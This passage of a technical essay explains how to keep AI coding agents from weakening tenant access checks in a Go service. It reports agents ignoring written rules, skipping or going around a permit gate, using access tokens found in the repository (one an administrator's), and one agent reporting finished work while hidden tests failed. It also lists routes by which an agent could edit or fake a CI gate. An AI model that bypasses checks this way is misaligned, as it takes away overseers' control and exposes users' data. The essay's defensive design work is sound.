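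The gate should therefore reject new sites by default instead of queueing them. An existing constructor will probably do for most requests. When several agents ask for the same thing, such as access for overnight jobs, a person can write or review one verified constructor for all of them. Kern thinks that even with human developers, mandatory review is sustainable only if the shared libraries cover almost everything application programmers need, so that they almost never have to write risky code themselves.

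Agents can do part of the review by listing the callers, tracing the arguments and drafting the record, so the reviewer has a specific claim to test. A person, or at least a different agent from the one that wrote the call, should make the decision. If an agent wrote the call on the mistaken assumption that the login layer checks membership, it is likely to repeat that assumption in the record.

Kern states that the method is for well-intentioned developers who make mistakes, not for authors a team must treat as untrusted or malicious. Even a complete list of reviewed sites does not rule out deliberate evasion. He points out that a determined programmer could get around `TrustedSqlString` by copying an attacker's text one character at a time, looking up each character in a table of literals. The code would compile, and every piece of the query would come from a constant. He has not found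 this to be a significant problem at Google, because the code is so obviously inappropriate that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it.

A coding agent under pressure to pass a gate could misuse a construction site that has already been reviewed. Suppose a reviewed function, `SystemUser()`, returns an `AuthenticatedUser` for nightly maintenance, and this account belongs to every tenant. If an agent's handler keeps failing the membership check, the agent could pass `SystemUser()` to `CheckTenantAccess` in place of the person who made the request. The query would then succeed, and the handler would show any tenant's invoices to anyone who requested them, but the list of construction sites wouldn't change. Reviewers therefore also have to check who can call the function that contains each site. Here they could make `SystemUser` private to the maintenance code, or give maintenance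 its own guard type that the invoice pages don't accept.

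## When the agent can edit the guard module itself

Go's visibility rules depend on which package code is in, not on who wrote it. A handler can't set the private fields of a `TenantAccess`, but a coding agent usually has write access to the whole repository, so it can change the constructor in the `access` package. It may do this innocently. Suppose an agent has to let support employees open customers' invoices, and its test keeps failing with "not a member of this tenant". The message comes from `CheckTenantAccess`, so any programmer would look there first, and deleting three lines there makes the test pass.

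### Four edits that compile

An agent can weaken the guarantee in four places:

| File | Example of an edit | Result | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructor | The branch for non-members writes a log entry instead of returning an error | Everybody gets a `TenantAccess` | Required human review |
| Specification | The rule for tenant access loses its membership condition | The generator produces a constructor without the test | Protected file |
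| Caller allowlist | The approved number of calls in one file rises from one to two | The gate accepts a call that nobody has reviewed | A gate that reads its own copy of the list |
| Gate script | The script ignores a failed comparison | The gate passes whatever the code contains | A gate that runs from a copy the agent can't write to |

The first two edits change who can read invoices, so a test can detect them. The other two don't change the program's behaviour but let a later mistake through, and each may be just one digit or one line of configuration in a long pull request.

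An agent can also change a specification without meaning to weaken it. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) had language models add the annotations that a program verifier needs. In 92 per cent of cases, the models preserved what the existing pre- and postconditions required. The changes in the other cases weren't necessarily harmful, but a team that lets an agent edit the specification has to check for them.

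### Written rules and one project's permit gate

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the agents' instruction file, such as "Do not edit the access package". Christopher Meiklejohn tried such rules in Zabriskie, a live-music app that he builds with Anthropic's Claude. His agents read the rules, acknowledged them and broke them. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes the gate he built next, which required every pull request to include a file called a permit. The permit declared which parts of the program the change touched and how risky the change was, and pointed to evidence such as test results.

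Agents skipped the permit, broke it or went around it nine times. Meiklejohn first expanded the instruction file, then added a script that blocked any push without a permit. But somebody had to install the script in each copy of the repository, and the agents had no reason to. The script also inspected the files on disk instead of the commits the agent was pushing, so a permit could pass locally and fail on the server. A later version regenerated the evidence before each push and then rejected the push because the files had changed, which blocked every push. Claude wrote most of these repairs. Meiklejohn approved them and admits he read them as if a sentence in a file were a constraint on the system.

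Eventually the agents filed correct permits. Then one of them added an animation, again with correct permits, and every page of the app went blank. The app crashed after the loading screen, which was all the tests had checked. People were using the app at a concert at the time, and Meiklejohn rolled back the release by hand because a repair through the gate would have taken about ten minutes.

A week later he removed the gate. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *The Tax on the Happy Path* that the gate had failed four times in the last 100 runs of the project's automatic checks, and each time the ordinary tests failed for the same reason. The gate's own checks on scope and risk had stopped nothing. Every update from the main branch also made a pull request's evidence out of date, so the same long tests had to run again.

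This is one developer's account of one project, and the 100 runs cover about a week. His count also doesn't measure how many agents kept to their declared scope because of the gate. Still, a gate for guard types could run into the same difficulties. It has to run on a server, where no agent can skip the installation, and it has to test whether a non-member gets access rather than whether somebody filled in a form. It should also be quick, and people need a way to bypass it during an outage.

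*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a rules file with a filter in a controlled experiment. Three agents worked on small projects that offered a forbidden shortcut, such as an old route into a service marked "do not use", next to an approved route that refused the request. The filter sat between the agent and the service, where it blocked and logged forbidden requests. In 90 steps with the filter, agents tried the forbidden route five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the filter blocked every request. In 45 runs without the filter, and with a neutral file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service seven times. The experiment can't show whether the rules file changes what agents attempt, because attempts were rare and a scripting error left the filter on in every run with the rules file and every run with no file.

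### Putting the files out of reach

An agent rarely needs to change the specification or the gate script, so a team can block edits to both. On GitHub, a push rule can block any commit that changes files in listed paths, according to GitHub's *About rulesets*. Push rules are available only for private and internal repositories on the Enterprise Cloud plan. Other teams can make the files read-only in the agent's working environment and require review for the rest.

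Agents have legitimate work in the `access` package, so the safeguard there is a person's approval. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, GitHub reads the `CODEOWNERS` file from the pull request's base branch, so an agent can't remove a reviewer and avoid that reviewer's approval in the same pull request. It could remove the reviewer in one pull request and edit the constructor in the next, so the `CODEOWNERS` file needs an owner too. A careless edit can also leave code without an owner, even if it deletes nothing. The last matching pattern takes precedence, so a later line that lists `/access/internal/` with no name after it leaves that directory without an owner. GitHub also skips any line with a syntax error.

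GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes an alternative for organisations, which is to keep the reviewing teams and their file patterns in the repository's settings instead of in a file that an agent could edit. Another setting cancels an approval when new commits arrive. Without it, an agent could get a sound constructor approved and then change it under the same approval.

Review works only if reviewers read these changes more carefully than usual, and there is little sign that they do. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that about 7 per cent of some 33,600 pull requests by AI agents changed the files that configure automatic builds and checks. Maintainers merged 67.8 per cent of those and 71.8 per cent of the others. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorts agents' pull requests by type of task, and found that maintainers merged 79 per cent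 of those about automatic checks, a higher rate than for most other tasks. Neither study counted how many of the changes weakened a check. Probably most of them didn't, which makes the harmful ones easier to miss.

The allowlist and the gate script need a third safeguard because GitHub normally runs the version of a workflow file in the pull request that triggers it, so an agent could rewrite the gate that checks its own change. An organisation can instead require a workflow from a separate source repository, and GitHub then ignores any filters that would limit it to certain files or branches. The result also needs protection, because anyone with write permission can set the state of any status check, and an agent with that permission could report a pass for a gate that never ran. A team can accept results from only one named app, but if that app is GitHub's own workflow runner, a rewritten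 workflow with the same job name can still report a pass.

For the tenant service, the gate could look like this:

```sh
set -e
# gate/   comes from a repository that agents cannot write to
# change/ is a fresh copy of the agent's proposed change
mkdir expected
gate/generate-guards gate/access.shen > expected/guards.go
diff -r expected change/access/internal/guards

(cd change && git grep -c 'NewUnverified' -- '*.go' \
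    ':!access/internal/guards') | sort > found-sites.txt
diff gate/allowed-sites.txt found-sites.txt
```

The generator, the specification and the approved list all come from `gate/`. If the script ran `make audit` inside `change/`, it would use the agent's makefile, and the agent could have changed what `audit` does. The fresh copy also matters, because the agent could otherwise alter files while the checks run. In an experiment in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), the final checks ran on a copy of the files taken after the agent's container had stopped.

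Lean's users make the same division for proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones, and recommends a tool called comparator for both. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, then checks outside the sandbox that the proof is valid and that it proves the theorem in the trusted file. Reservoir's *lean eval*, a set of benchmark problems, lists which files belong to the solver and which it should leave alone, including the statement and the build configuration. The result is only as reliable as the trusted file, and one participant in the Lean community's chat archive warns that generating that file from an untrusted source such as an AI is "an easy trap".

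None of these settings helps if the agent can change them. When Meiklejohn removed his gate, the only step that required administrator rights was taking it off the list of required checks. An agent with an administrator's access token could take that step too, so the agent should have its own account with fewer rights.

### What Shen-Backpressure's audit gate detects

Shen-Backpressure addresses the first of the four edits with its audit gate, which fails the build if a manual edit makes the generated code stop matching the specification. The simplest check is to run the generator again and compare its output with the existing code, as the script above does. If an agent deletes `if !isMember` from the generated `NewTenantAccess`, the new copy still contains that line, so the comparison fails.

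The comparison has to cover the whole directory. In Go, every file in a package can use the package's private names, so an agent could leave `guards.go` untouched and add a second file with a function that sets the fields of a `TenantAccess` directly. Comparing only `guards.go` would miss the extra file, but `diff -r` reports it.

Even a complete comparison shows only that the code matches the specification:

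| Change | Does the comparison fail? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the generated constructor by hand | Yes |
| Someone removes the membership condition from the specification and regenerates the code | No, if the gate uses the edited specification |
| The specification accepted any boolean from the start | No |
| A wrapper such as `OpenForSupport` passes `true` | No, because the wrapper is not generated |
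| The query in `CheckTenantAccess` loses its tenant condition | No, for the same reason |
| The generator leaves out a condition | No, because both copies have the same fault |

Brooks's published example passes such an audit, although three lines of client code can access any tenant's data. The audit rules out only one kind of tampering, so reviewers still have to check the wording of the rules and the wrappers.

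### Is a generator worth the extra trust?

singron, who raised the objection about `true`, also asked why anyone would generate guard types at all. Somebody who wrote the constructor by hand would have included the signature and expiry checks that the specification lacked. Another commenter, vrm, thought that the whole pattern would be trivial in Rust, with private fields and ordinary constructors, and asked what the tool would add.

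Brooks conceded that his generator adds "not much" to a project written only in Rust with a handful of rules. He said Rust's own mechanisms are stronger than Go's because Rust has no zero values to forge. He also called the argument for the generator fairly weak where people write the constructors carefully by hand. He thinks it has more to offer when a language model writes them, and he gave two further reasons.

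One advantage of a generator is that a single specification can produce guard types in several languages, so the build detects any difference between them. If a team writes the same constructor separately in Rust and TypeScript, nothing keeps the two consistent. This advantage matters for two servers in different languages that handle the same data. It matters less for a server and a web page, because the user controls the browser and the server has to check membership whatever the page has done. Each server also still needs its own `CheckTenantAccess` with its own query, which the generator doesn't write.

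The other reason is that reviewers can read the short specification while the audit gate keeps the code consistent with it. This saves little reading for `NewTenantAccess`, since the Go function has only a few lines and a reviewer has to know Shen to read the rule. The saving grows with the number of constructors. For twenty guard types in three languages, reviewers would read 20 rules and one generator instead of 60 handwritten constructors.

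The team then has to trust that generator too. A mistake in a handwritten constructor affects one type in one language, but a generator that mishandles one kind of condition can weaken every type with that condition, and the faulty code will still pass the audit. Brooks acknowledged that his method requires a lot of trust in the generator. But a generator rarely changes, and a team can test it and read its output once. The tenant example has four types in one language, so handwritten constructors leave less to trust there.

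Other projects rely on specifications even more heavily. *Djinnlang* (2026) proposes a design in which the human-written specification is the only trusted file. A language model writes the code and the proofs, other parts of the toolchain verify them, and the programmer can throw the code away and generate it again. Simon Willison reports that the company StrongDM AI has published a coding agent called Attractor as three text files that describe it in detail but contain no code. Readers are meant to give the files to their own agents. Auditing by regenerating the code couldn't work there, because a model may produce different code each time. Shen-Backpressure's generator is an ordinary program, so an auditor can compare its output line by line.

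### Tests that must fail to get access

Most tests confirm that a permitted action works. A negative test tries to obtain a guard value without being entitled to it and passes only if the attempt fails:

```go
func TestMembershipIsRequired(t *testing.T) {
    ctx := context.Background()
    members := openTestDatabase(t) // Alice belongs to Acme only

    if _, err := members.CheckTenantAccess(ctx, alice, acme); err != nil {
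        t.Fatalf("Alice was refused access to Acme: %v", err)
    }
    _, err := members.CheckTenantAccess(ctx, alice, globex)
    if !errors.Is(err, access.ErrNotMember) {
        t.Fatalf("expected a refusal for Globex, got: %v", err)
    }
}
```

The first call is a control and has to succeed, because otherwise a constructor that refused everyone would pass the test. The second call has to fail because the user isn't a member, since a database outage would also make it fail. To let the test distinguish the two, the constructor has to return a named error, `ErrNotMember`, rather than an anonymous one created inline.

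This test detects changes that the audit gate misses. If the specification loses its membership condition, or the query loses its tenant condition, Alice gets into Globex and the test fails. The test doesn't cover wrappers that an agent adds later, so each new construction site needs its own negative test.

Another kind of negative test confirms that forbidden code doesn't compile. The team writes a small program outside the `access` directory that imports the raw constructors, and the gate tries to build it:

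```sh
if go build ./testdata/import_guards 2> message.txt; then
    echo "client code can import the raw constructors"
    exit 1
fi
grep -q 'use of internal package' message.txt
```

If someone moves the generated package out of `internal`, the program compiles and the gate fails. The last line rejects a build that failed for some other reason, such as a typing error in the test program. TypeScript's `@ts-expect-error` comment serves the same purpose by causing an error if the next line compiles.

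To find out whether the negative tests work, a team can delete the membership check in a throwaway copy and run the tests. If they still pass, they don't test the check.

These tests belong with the gate, not with the code the agent edits. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23 per cent of coding agents' commits added or changed test files, compared with 13 per cent of other commits. Among commits that changed tests, 36 per cent of agents' commits added mocks (stand-ins for real parts of the program), compared with 26 per cent of other commits. A mock of the membership table that always refuses Globex would let the negative test pass even if someone deleted the tenant condition from the real query.

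An agent can also build its misunderstanding of the task into its own tests. In Dhuri's experiment, OpenAI's Codex CLI passed 99.0 per cent of the hidden tests without the rules file and 67.7 per cent with it, because it read one of the rules as adding a requirement that the task didn't have. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it said the work was complete and correctly reported that all its own tests passed, but more than half of the hidden tests failed.

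### A second check outside the program

All the safeguards so far protect the source code of one program. If a bad edit gets past them, that program still has a database password that can read every tenant's invoices. A second check outside the program limits what data the edited program can access.

PostgreSQL can do part of this with row-level security, which adds a condition to every query on a table, whatever the query's author wrote:

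```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY members_only ON invoices FOR SELECT USING (
    EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM memberships m
            WHERE m.tenant_id = invoices.tenant_id
              AND m.user_id = current_setting('app.user_id')::bigint));
```

For each invoice, the database looks for a row that makes the current user a member of the invoice's tenant, and it leaves out invoices without one, even if the query is just `SELECT * FROM invoices`. The table's owner and the database's administrators normally bypass these policies, so the web service has to connect under a different account that can read the memberships but not change them.

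The policy reads the user's number from the setting `app.user_id`, which the program sets. A handler that sets it to 23 gets user 23's invoices, the same problem as with `isMember`. Row-level security alone therefore protects against forgotten or faulty conditions, but not against a false user number.

To stop that as well, a separate invoice service can hold the only password for the invoice table and identify the user from the signed login token that the web service passes on. The web service can't forge a token for another user because only the login service has the private key. The token has to list the invoice service in its audience, or the login service has to issue a second token that does.

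Suppose an agent has written a handler with `true` for `isMember`, and Alice (user 17) of Acme (tenant 42) asks for invoice 9001 of Globex (tenant 43):

1. Alice's browser sends her login token and a request for `/tenants/43/invoices/9001`.
2. The handler creates a `TenantAccess` for user 17 and tenant 43. The compiler and the raw constructor both accept it.
3. The handler asks the invoice service for invoice 9001 and passes on Alice's token.
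4. The invoice service makes the same checks on the token as `Authenticate` and reads user 17 from it.
5. It opens a transaction, sets `app.user_id` to 17 and queries invoice 9001.
6. PostgreSQL finds that the invoice belongs to tenant 43 and looks for a membership of user 17 in tenant 43. There is only one for tenant 42, so the query returns nothing.
7. The invoice service answers that there is no such invoice, and the handler has nothing to show.

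If Alice asks for one of Acme's invoices, the same steps find her membership and return it.

| Fault in the web service | Guard types only | With row-level security | With a separate invoice service as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handler passes `true` for Globex | Leak | Refused | Refused |
| A query lacks its tenant condition | Leak | Refused | Refused |
| A handler claims to act for another user | Leak | Leak | Refused |
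| A handler reuses a token that another user sent earlier | Leak | Leak | Leak until the token expires |

One commenter on Brooks's project asked how his guards compare with Open Policy Agent, a separate program that evaluates access rules. Like the invoice service, Open Policy Agent keeps the rules out of the web service's code, but it relies on the handler to enforce its decisions, and an AI agent can write a handler that ignores them. The invoice service doesn't rely on the handler, because it doesn't send the data when it denies a request.

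The outer check needs the same protection as the guard module. Teams often keep database policies as files in the main repository, where an agent could edit `members_only` along with the constructor. The policy and the invoice service should be in a repository the agent can't write to, and the agent shouldn't have the password that changes policies. Agents do use credentials they find. At one boundary, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model used an access token it found in the repository in all five of Dhuri's runs without the rules file. With the rules file, it made one attempt in five runs, using an administrator's token from a backup file, and the filter blocked the attempt. Dhuri had also left four companies' access keys in every agent's environment by mistake. One run printed them all, but no agent used another company's key.
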